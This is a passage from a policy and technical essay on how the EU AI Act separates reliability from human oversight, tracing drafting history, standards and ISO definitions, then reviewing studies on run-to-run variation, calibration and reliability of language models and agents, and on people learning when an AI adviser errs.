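The Act covers predictability in several articles and links them. The instructions under Article 13 must describe the Article 14 oversight measures, including any technical help with interpreting outputs. They are also the obvious place for the recruiter to learn the "capacities and limitations" that, under Article 14(4)(a), she must be able to understand. But the instructions are addressed to the deployer, and if they stay with the employer's purchasing department, the provider's warning about two-column CVs won't reach the recruiter, who could use it.

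Annex IV brings these subjects closest together. Point 3 requires one account of the system's expected accuracy, its "foreseeable unintended outcomes" and the oversight measures needed under Article 14. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of those measures. A provider that took these requirements seriously would have to ask whether its oversight measures suit the errors it expects. A list of known weaknesses might be enough for tool B, while tool A would require enough staff time to read every application. But the Annex lists what the documentation must contain and doesn't expressly require the provider to match the measures to the errors.

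Langer and colleagues expect that auditors could evaluate accuracy against standards and quality thresholds, much as they do for other software, but effective oversight is much harder to test. An auditor can confirm that a system has a stop button or that its overseer took a training course without learning whether the overseer catches mistakes. Finding out would require watching people supervise the system and counting the errors they detect, which is slow and expensive, and the results may not apply to another workplace. A software firm could therefore document a 4% error rate and describe its override button without anyone having measured how many of the 16 expected mistakes in 400 applications a recruiter would notice.

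## How did EU drafting and technical standards separate reliability from oversight?

An auditor can check a hiring tool's accuracy under Article 15 and its override button under Article 14 without comparing the two. EU bodies were already separating reliability from oversight in 2018, before the Act, when they were discussing autonomous weapons and civilian AI at the same time, although one of those bodies at first treated predictability as part of control.

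### A weapons idea reaches civilian AI in 2018

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies is an independent body that advises the President of the European Commission, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (March 2018) covers weapons, self-driving cars and software bots together. The group wrote that meaningful human control "was first suggested" for weapons, citing the campaign group Article 36, and treated it as essential for moral responsibility.

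The group called for transparent and predictable systems under its principle of autonomy, because users could not otherwise intervene in them or switch them off when they thought this morally necessary. This is close to the ICRC's reasoning about weapons, although the group applied it to all "autonomous" technology. The group put reliability under a different principle, on safety, along with protection against hacking. It had therefore already separated reliability from control, but it kept predictability with control.

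Its rapporteur was the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven. Nine days earlier, he and Santoni de Sio had published *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which began to apply the principle from the weapons debate to self-driving cars. They proposed two conditions for control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of its environment, and its results must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation. Ideas from the weapons debate thus reached EU advice on civilian AI.

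In September 2018, the European Parliament voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, for an EU common position on autonomous weapons. Under its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the position was to ensure meaningful human control over the weapons' critical functions, "including during deployment" (quoted in Conn, 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*).

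EU diplomats wanted to keep such rules away from civilian technology. The day before the vote, the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, told Parliament that the CCW was the right forum for these weapons and warned against hampering civilian research, including research on AI, according to a summary by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*.

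The Commission had meanwhile appointed 52 experts to write ethical guidance for AI. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published in December, listed ten requirements alphabetically to stress that they were equally important. Human oversight (fourth) and robustness (eighth) were separate requirements.

The oversight requirement called for users to be free to depart from a system's recommendation, and for more or earlier human intervention as the system's impact on society grew. It did not repeat the ethics group's point that people cannot intervene in a system they cannot predict. The experts instead used the word "predictable" in their advice on testing, where they wanted developers to monitor whether a model operated within "well-understood and predictable bounds".

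The experts still did not separate reliability cleanly from oversight. Under oversight, they also asked for more extensive testing of more autonomous systems. Under robustness, they included a fall-back plan in which a system in difficulty might ask for a human operator before continuing. A hiring tool that sends an unreadable CV to a recruiter would be following that plan, but the recruiter would probably consider this oversight.

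### When reproducibility disappeared

The December 2018 draft put reproducibility under robustness. Reproducibility there mainly meant that independent evaluators could confirm a system's results, and the experts thought non-determinism could make this difficult. They warned that a lack of reproducibility could lead to unintended discrimination and listed "algorithmic repeatability" among the subjects that needed more research.

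The final Ethics Guidelines of April 2019 reduced the ten requirements to seven. These included "human agency and oversight" and, separately, "technical robustness and safety", which covered accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. Reproducibility now meant that an AI experiment behaves the same way when repeated under the same conditions, which is nearly the same as repeatability. A tool that scores the same application 71 and then 78 would not be reproducible in this sense.

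The experts also linked the two requirements: the less oversight people could exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it would need. If testing can make up for weak oversight in this way, a law can put the two in separate articles without losing much. The ethics group argued instead that people can't intervene in what they can't predict. On that view, a provider that doesn't know how its tool behaves has also failed to make it fit for oversight.

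The Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI put "robustness and accuracy" and "human oversight" under separate headings. Under the first, it asked for requirements "ensuring that outcomes are reproducible". A non-deterministic tool could perhaps have met this requirement if the provider had stored the model version, the settings and the random numbers behind each score. An auditor could then recreate Anna's score exactly, although her place in the ranking would still have depended on chance.

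One of the White Paper's examples of oversight did depend on reliability. A driverless car would stop operating in poor visibility, when its sensors might become less reliable. The ICRC's operational constraints are very similar, since they also use a known weakness to determine where a machine may work. Recital 73 of the Act still calls for built-in operational constraints that a system cannot override, but it doesn't tie them to known weaknesses.

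Reproducibility remained in EU documents for the rest of 2020. In July the expert group presented its final self-assessment checklist (available through the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page). Developers using it had to consider whether low reliability or reproducibility could have damaging consequences. In October the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law requiring the operations of high-risk AI to be reproducible.

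The Commission's April 2021 proposal did not require reproducibility. Article 15 instead required systems to "perform consistently" in their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission therefore dropped the reproducibility requirement while drafting, probably between October 2020 and April 2021, before Parliament and the Council negotiated the text.

The change matters in practice. A rule requiring reproducible outcomes would probably have covered the roughly 77 in 1,000 verdicts that tool A's random errors changed between two runs, but Article 15(1), on its plain reading, does not cover them.

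The Commission may have chosen its wording because its own experts had said that repeatability needed more research, and because a strict rule could have excluded useful systems whose variation harms nobody. It may also have thought that "consistently" covered the point. These are guesses, and its choice of word doesn't prove that it meant to allow erratic outputs.

### Did the drafters borrow from the weapons debate?

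No known drafting document shows that the Commission, Parliament or the Council took the idea of human oversight in Article 14 from the autonomous weapons talks, or based the Act's separation of oversight from accuracy on those talks.

The documents instead point to the 2019 Guidelines as the main source. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the Commission wrote that the requirements for high-risk systems came from these Guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Recital 27 of the Act also refers to the Guidelines and their seven principles.

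The expert group said it had derived its requirements from fundamental rights and five ethical principles. It took the principles from AI4People, a research project that had reviewed the ethics group's nine principles along with 36 others. The researchers sorted them under four headings from medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) and added a fifth, explicability.

The weapons debate may therefore have had an indirect influence, through the ethics group's statement and the AI4People review. But the December 2018 draft left out the part most relevant to predictability. The ethics group had included predictable systems under autonomy, whereas the draft's autonomy principle was mostly about a person's right to know that she is dealing with AI, to opt out and to withdraw.

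The expert group knew about the weapons debate. In the same draft, it described weapons without meaningful human control as a critical concern and supported Parliament's September 2018 resolution. Agence Europe's *Prudent guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reported that the final version still supported Parliament's position. However, the draft discussed weapons in a chapter on ethical purpose, separately from its practical requirements for human oversight. The group's members also disagreed about how much concern each of the listed uses deserved.

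Parliament's report on civil and military AI, adopted in January 2021, three months before the Commission's proposal, is a closer match and could be cited as evidence of borrowing. According to Digital Watch's *European Parliament adopts report on civil and military uses of AI*, the report accepted autonomous weapons as lawful only under strict human control, with a person able to take command at any time. Janes' *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI* quotes the report's author as saying that operators must be able to correct or disable AI "in case of unforeseen behaviour". Article 14 of the proposal required that people be able to detect "unexpected performance" and stop the system.

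The AI Act's rule on stopping a system uses ordinary words for dealing with a machine that goes wrong, though they resemble those used in the weapons debate. EU machinery law had required emergency stops for decades, so the drafters did not need the weapons debate to suggest such a rule.

The choice of terms is also weak evidence against borrowing from the weapons debate. Eight days after the Commission proposed "human oversight" for civilian AI, the EU adopted the regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research and development. The regulation bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow for meaningful human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" was therefore available to EU legislators, but the Commission did not use it in Article 14.

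Scholars have found common ground between the AI Act and the autonomous weapons talks, but no link in their drafting. Kowalczewska (2024), in *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*, argues that the two share ethical foundations, especially the view that people must remain responsible for what machines do. She attributes the Act's military exclusion mainly to the division of powers between the EU and its member states, which retain responsibility for national security, and less to ethical differences between civilian and military AI.

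The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) describes a "single normative thread" joining civilian AI ethics, IHL and defence-industrial policy. It cites as evidence that the Defence Fund requires meaningful human control while the Act excludes military systems. This shows that EU rules on civilian AI and defence express related values, but not that one set of drafters copied the other.

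The "two-tier" proposal for the weapons talks, which Kowalczewska describes, is a useful comparison. In July 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden suggested banning autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating the rest. They defined human control as covering the weapon's whole life, including testing its reliability and predictability during development and limiting targets, time and area when commanders deployed it.

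All of these countries except Norway were also negotiating the AI Act at that time. In Geneva they treated reliability and predictability as part of human control, while the draft Act in Brussels covered accuracy and oversight in separate articles. This suggests that the two structures developed separately, though different ministries probably handled the two negotiations and may simply not have compared them.

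Most likely, therefore, the two debates shared some people and values, particularly in 2018, but their rules developed largely independently. A Commission working paper citing the ICRC or the CCW talks as a source for Article 14 would change that assessment.

### What the European standards cover

Technical standards could reconnect reliability and oversight, which the Commission put in separate articles. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published the reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

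The Commission made its request in May 2023, before the legislators had agreed the final Act. It listed ten subjects, with separate entries for risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The drafts that matter most for predictability are as follows:

| Draft | Title | Articles it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | AI risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18229-1 | AI trustworthiness framework, Part 1: Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 |
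| prEN 18229-2 | AI trustworthiness framework, Part 2: Accuracy and robustness | 15 |

Part 1 of the draft trustworthiness framework covers what people can see and do, and Part 2 covers how well the system performs. This division makes sense for experts who design screens and experts who measure error rates, but run-to-run variation concerns both groups. With a hiring tool, for example, someone has to measure how much the scores vary and make sure the recruiter sees the result. If each group leaves this to the other, a provider could follow both parts and still give the recruiter a score of 71 without showing how much it varies.

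Article 9(4) of the Act gives standard-writers a reason to connect reliability and oversight, because it requires providers to consider how the requirements for high-risk systems interact when they choose measures against risk. Suppose a hiring tool with a 4% error rate makes 16 mistakes among 400 applications, and the recruiter catches three-quarters of them, leaving 4. The provider then halves the error rate, so the tool makes only 8 mistakes, but the recruiter trusts it more and catches only 40% of them, leaving 4.8 on average. Separate tests of accuracy and oversight would miss this increase, because they would show a more accurate tool and the same override button.

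The risk management standard is the natural place to check that providers fit their oversight measures to the errors they have measured, since it can draw on results from both parts of the trustworthiness framework. The titles of the three drafts don't show whether the standard requires providers to do this.

The standards are late, which is one reason the legislators postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission had asked for them by April 2025, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main ones ready by the last quarter of 2026. That month they also released a draft on a different subject, quality management, for public comment. The progress of the three drafts in the table as of late 2026 is unconfirmed.

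### How ISO/IEC 22989 defines the terms

ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI concepts and terms, defines predictability as the property of an AI system that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about its output, and reliability as the property of consistent intended behaviour and results. Providers can already consult the document, which CEN and CENELEC adopted as a European standard in 2023.

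The definition of predictability allows a tool's outputs to vary. Suppose a provider knows that repeated scores for one application average 75, with a standard deviation of 4 points. It can reliably assume that about 95% of them will lie between 67 and 83, because 1.96 × 4 ≈ 8. The tool is then predictable to the provider within that range. A recruiter who sees one score and doesn't know how much the scores vary can't make the same assumption, and the definition doesn't specify which stakeholder must be able to make it.

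The ICRC's definition is broader because it includes effects. An anti-personnel mine could therefore meet the ISO definition but not the ICRC's, because its output is predictable but its effects may not be.

The ICRC and ISO accounts of reliability are closer. Both concern how consistently a system works as intended, but the ICRC defines reliability as what people know about that consistency, while ISO defines it as a property of the system.

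ISO/IEC 22989 also defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a person or another outside agent intervene in its functioning. The definition doesn't require predictability, so an erratic system with a working stop button could be controllable in the ISO sense, though not in the ICRC's.

These definitions have limited legal force, because a terminology standard doesn't require any system to have the properties it defines. A harmonised standard could adopt the ISO definition and add a test, such as a maximum spread of scores over ten runs, but the definition doesn't specify what the limit should be.

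### Commission guidelines on the high-risk requirements

The Commission also plans to explain the requirements itself. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, published in May 2026, address only whether a system counts as high-risk. They state that further guidelines will cover the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers.

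According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission says in its classification draft that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it. If human involvement could take a system out of the high-risk category, a software firm could avoid the accuracy and testing rules by telling employers to have a recruiter approve every ranking.

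The Commission could clarify in guidelines on the requirements whether "consistently" in Articles 9 and 15 covers repeated runs on the same input, and whether the recruiter must learn how much the scores vary. Those guidelines would not settle either point conclusively because, as the Commission notes, they are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

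## How unpredictable are language models and AI agents?

A language model's answers often vary enough between runs to change decisions, which is why it matters whether "consistently" in the AI Act covers repeated runs. The amount of variation depends heavily on the model, the task and the measure.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and then draws a token at random according to them, which engineers call sampling. The standard formula for the probability of token i is:

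p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the token's score and T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. Suppose a hiring tool has written "The candidate's experience is", and the most likely next words are "strong", "adequate" and "limited", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. If we ignore all other words, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "strong" to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%.

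Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer. If the model draws "limited" instead of "strong", a lower score will probably follow. Long answers vary even when the model strongly favours one token at every step. If the top token has a 99% chance each time, the chance of drawing it 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the variation

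The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so "temperature zero" means the software always takes the top-scoring token. This should make the answer repeatable, but in practice it usually doesn't. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In one test, adding the same eight numbers in many shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

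Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would change from one run to the next. A common theory is that it changes because graphics chips do many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. But He ran the same matrix multiplication on such a chip 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time.

He found that the main cause is how servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up its additions. The recruiter's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server is deterministic in the sense that an identical batch would give an identical result, but the recruiter can't see or control the batch.

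These rounding differences are tiny and normally don't change which token is chosen, because the top token is well ahead. They can change the choice when two tokens have almost the same score.

To measure the effect, He gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8% chance of being identical. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

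He then replaced the operations that depend on batch size with versions that always add in the same order, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The deterministic software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement. The improved version still took about 60% longer than the normal software, though he had not put much effort into optimising it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adopted the same explanation and announced a deterministic option for SGLang, a program for running language models.

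Run-to-run variation is therefore partly a choice about cost. However, a software firm that rents its model can't make that choice, because the supplier runs the servers. The guarantee is also narrow. He notes that the same calculation may give a different result on another chip or software version, so an upgrade could change an applicant's score.

The Feynman experiment compares exact wording, which is a much stricter test than most users need. The answers that say "Queens" and those that say "New York City" are both true, since Queens is part of the city. A hiring tool could likewise word its reasons in 80 ways and still give a candidate the same score.

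### Why a repeatable model can still surprise its users

Even a deterministic tool can surprise a recruiter, because she rarely receives exactly the same application twice. One applicant writes that she "managed six people" and another that she "led a team of six". If the tool scores the first 71 and the second 78, it will give those scores every time, but perhaps nobody expected the difference.

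Determinism can also hide how close a decision was. Suppose the model's probabilities are 51% for "interview" and 49% for "reject". With ordinary sampling, repeated runs would return each answer about half the time. At temperature zero, every run returns "interview", so the tool looks certain.

Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the research firm SparkToro, asked 142 people to write a prompt about headphones for a family member who travels. Almost no two prompts looked alike, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. Yet four brands (Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple) each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 AI answers.

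Fishkin's team also repeated 12 fixed prompts 60 to 100 times on each chatbot or search tool. ChatGPT and Google's AI search each returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time. Repeated runs could show fairly well which brands these products tend to recommend, but no one could predict the next list. Fishkin's research partner sells AI tracking tools, and an open request for recommendations leaves more room for variation than a yes-or-no verdict. Still, similar variation in a shortlist of five applicants out of 400 would matter to the people just below the cut-off.

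### Agreement between runs and success on every run

The simplest measure of repeatability is how often two runs agree. If a tool has a chance p of reaching the right verdict on a case, and its runs are independent, two runs agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

For tool A, which misjudges any application 4% of the time, this gives 92.3%. The other 7.7% corresponds to the 77 changed verdicts per 1,000 applications in the earlier example.

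Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study by a Princeton University group that includes Arvind Narayanan, use a related measure. They run each task several times, take the share of successes p̂, and average this quantity over all tasks:

(2p̂ − 1)²

The result is 1 if a task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Over many runs, tool A would get about 0.85 and tool B, whose mistakes never change, would get 1. But a tool that is wrong every time also gets 1, so the result means little without an accuracy figure.

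Users who need a tool to be right every time need a stricter measure, such as the chance that all k runs succeed. Researchers often call this pass^k, and call the chance that at least one run succeeds pass@k. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k is pᵏ and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance of success on one run | At least one success in 4 runs | Success on all 4 runs | Success on all 10 runs |
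|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 35% |
| 96% | over 99.99% | 85% | 66% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96% | 90% |

The table is calculated as if every case were equally difficult. In practice, errors tend to cluster on particular cases, and comparing actual results with pᵏ shows how much. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues asked ChatGPT whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers, repeating each question ten times in identical words. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, GPT-5 mini answered 80% correctly in mid-2025 and was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses. A year earlier, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 76.5% and 66.3% on the same two measures.

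If the model had had the same 80% chance of being right on every hypothesis, it would have been right all ten times on only about 11% of them (0.8¹⁰). Most of its errors must therefore have fallen on particular hypotheses, as tool B's do. SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times. The Answers Kept Changing* instead describes the 73% as the share of cases with consistent answers, but an equal 80% chance on every hypothesis would give about 11% for that as well.

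The errors also followed a pattern. GPT-5 mini correctly identified only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses, because it usually answered that the research supported them. That kind of failure is foreseeable once it has been measured. The remaining errors look more like chance. Cicek reported that several hypotheses received five "true" answers and five "false" ones.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

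A tool that varies or makes mistakes is easier to use if it can indicate which of its answers are doubtful. *Calibration* measures whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compute:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose the hiring tool gives 90% confidence for 200 applications and 60% for another 200, and is right on 170 of the first and 140 of the second. Its accuracy is 85% and 70%, so the error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075. It was slightly too confident about the first group and not confident enough about the second.

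Good calibration may not help the recruiter find a tool's errors. If tool A reported 96% confidence in all 400 verdicts and 384 were right, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores would not help her find the 16 wrong ones. She needs *discrimination*, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by pairing each success with each failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5.

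Rabanser and colleagues combine the two properties in a third measure, the Brier score, which is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. They subtract this average from 1 so that higher is better, and use the result as their overall score for predictability. Tool A scores 0.96 even though it states the same confidence every time, because it is usually right. The score therefore partly measures accuracy, although they present their metrics as independent of it.

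### The Princeton study of agents

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a language model plus software that lets it act in a loop. A hiring agent, for instance, might read an application, look up a foreign qualification and email the applicant.

The Princeton group borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering:

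- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- **Robustness:** whether success rates hold up when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

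Their definition of "predictability" is much narrower than the ICRC's, which covers what people know in advance, including the consequences. An agent could get a perfect score on their measure even if its users had no idea what its actions would lead to.

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as finding information on the web and working with files. They also did 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. The group dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

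Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero, the most repeatable setting. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so a firm that builds its hiring tool on one can't choose that setting.

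Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and tiny on the more open-ended GAIA tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less consistent, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem.

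Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Recent models were clearly better calibrated, meaning they estimated more accurately how often they succeed. Discrimination, the ability to identify which attempts failed, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

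The group publishes results for each model. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give these figures, with 1 as the best possible score below the first row:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
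| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Safety (not part of the overall score) | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points and reliability by 0.08, but reliability started at 0.81 and had less room to grow, so it is fairer to compare how much closer each came to a perfect score. GPT-5.5 cut the failure rate by almost half and the shortfall in reliability by about 40%, so reliability nearly kept up with accuracy on these airline tasks. The shortfall in consistency, however, fell by only about 18%. This comparison shows the best case, since the group found much smaller gains on GAIA.

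The improvement in predictability also looks less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. An agent with 79.5% accuracy that stated 79.5% confidence on every task would score 1 − 0.795 × 0.205 ≈ 0.84, the same as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.69, below the 0.76 it would have scored by stating its own average accuracy on every task. With only 26 tasks and five runs each, these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that the newer model's stated confidence added little information beyond its average success rate.

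In response to the objection that reliability will come automatically as models improve, Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks. They accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and they concede that consistency isn't always desirable, for example in a brainstorming tool. That exception hardly applies to a hiring tool, whose users want equal applicants to get equal scores.

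The study is limited to two sets of tasks and one software set-up for each, and it relies on a language model to judge rule violations. The researchers think that running their agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than agents tuned for the highest accuracy would be.

### Measurements on models from late 2026

Two studies from November 2026 cover newer models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and under the strictest measure a model must succeed consistently across both repeated runs and variants.

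The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but on the strict measure they passed an average of 85.8% of the families. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, so even the best model failed about one family in 13. The weakest of the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues highlight passed only 18.6%, although all 12 solved at least 98.5% of the families when the researchers allowed retries. These models mostly had the ability but did not use it consistently.

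The team chose its original prompts partly because they were hard for models, so the percentages don't apply to easy questions in general. Each prompt had to make at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 answer wrongly at least once in four runs. Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less on them than on text tasks. This is a bigger concern for a tool that reads scanned CVs as images than for one that receives plain text.

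*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents on difficult engineering tasks, running each task five times and awarding partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of runs, compared with 23.4% for GPT-6 Astra, and fully solved 47 tasks at least once, compared with Astra's 36. But Astra solved 15 tasks on all five runs, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5, and its scores on a given task varied about half as much. A customer who can check several attempts would prefer Opus 5.5, but one who gets a single attempt might prefer Astra.

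Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score, varying by only ±0.4 from run to run, but it was the least consistent on individual tasks, where its scores had a standard deviation of 16.9 points. The overall score stayed steady because good and bad runs on different tasks cancelled out. The model would therefore count as very consistent on the variance measure that Nolte and colleagues suggested for the AI Act.

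None of these studies tested hiring, and their results vary too much between tasks to give an error rate for a tool that ranks applicants. But they suggest that a new model that scores high on accuracy may not give the same applicant the same result twice.

### Why long tasks make agents harder to predict

An agent's errors accumulate because each step builds on the last. If every step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of finishing n steps correctly is pⁿ. Suppose the hiring agent takes six steps for each applicant and gets each step right 99.5% of the time. The chance that it handles an applicant without error is 0.995⁶ ≈ 97%, so it would make at least one mistake on about 12 of the 400 applicants.

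The same formula gives the number of steps at which an agent becomes as likely to fail as to succeed, n = ln 0.5 / ln p. That is about 69 steps at a 99% success rate per step and 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets the agent take about ten times as many steps.

Real agents may do worse than this, because the formula assumes that the risk of a mistake stays the same throughout. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured agents on long tasks and found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. The first mistake tended to come about a third of the way through. An agent that noticed and repaired its mistakes would do better than the formula predicts, but agents rarely recovered in these tests. Larger models were more accurate at each step, though none was perfect on any non-trivial task.

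The steps an agent takes are uncertain, as well as the result. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents used similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. The order could matter a great deal with a hiring agent. On one run it might check an applicant's foreign diploma before writing to her, and on the next it might send her a rejection before checking the diploma.

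## Can people oversee a system whose errors they cannot anticipate?

The ICRC claims that supervision depends on predictability. More than thirty years of experiments on people using flight simulators, simple games and writing assistants, though not weapons, partly support this. People can catch failures they had no way of expecting if the failures are easy to see and they are paying attention. Errors that look like ordinary output are much harder to catch, and knowing where to look helps a great deal with those.

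### Learning when an adviser is wrong

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn which cases an AI adviser gets wrong. They hired online workers to play an assembly-line game in which an AI called Marvin advised whether each object was defective. The objects varied in shape, size and colour. The worker could accept the advice or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and using the button earned nothing.

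With those payoffs, accepting the advice makes sense only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time (0.04p > 0.16(1 − p) gives p > 0.8). The workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, because the researchers had decided at random what made an object defective, so they could earn a good score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

One worker's Marvin always failed on small circles. She first learned to distrust small red ones, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that the colour didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes before about round 45.

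Workers earned more when the system's errors followed a simple pattern, such as "red squares", than when the pattern had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less as the objects gained more visible features. This is discouraging for human oversight of hiring systems, since a job application has far more features than a coloured shape.

The researchers also varied how random the errors were. In the least random version, Marvin was wrong about every object in a certain group and right about everything else. In two noisier versions, it was wrong about 85% or 70% of the group and still right about everything else. Workers learned all three patterns with practice. In the last version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the group and 15% of everything else, and the share of workers who made the best choice hardly improved, staying close to 50%.

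The payoffs may explain part of that result. Outside the group, accepting Marvin's advice in the last version earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. So even a worker who fully understood the pattern had little reason to accept the advice.

Bansal and colleagues concluded that equally accurate systems can lead to different team performance. They advised developers to consider a slightly less accurate system if people can learn its errors more easily.

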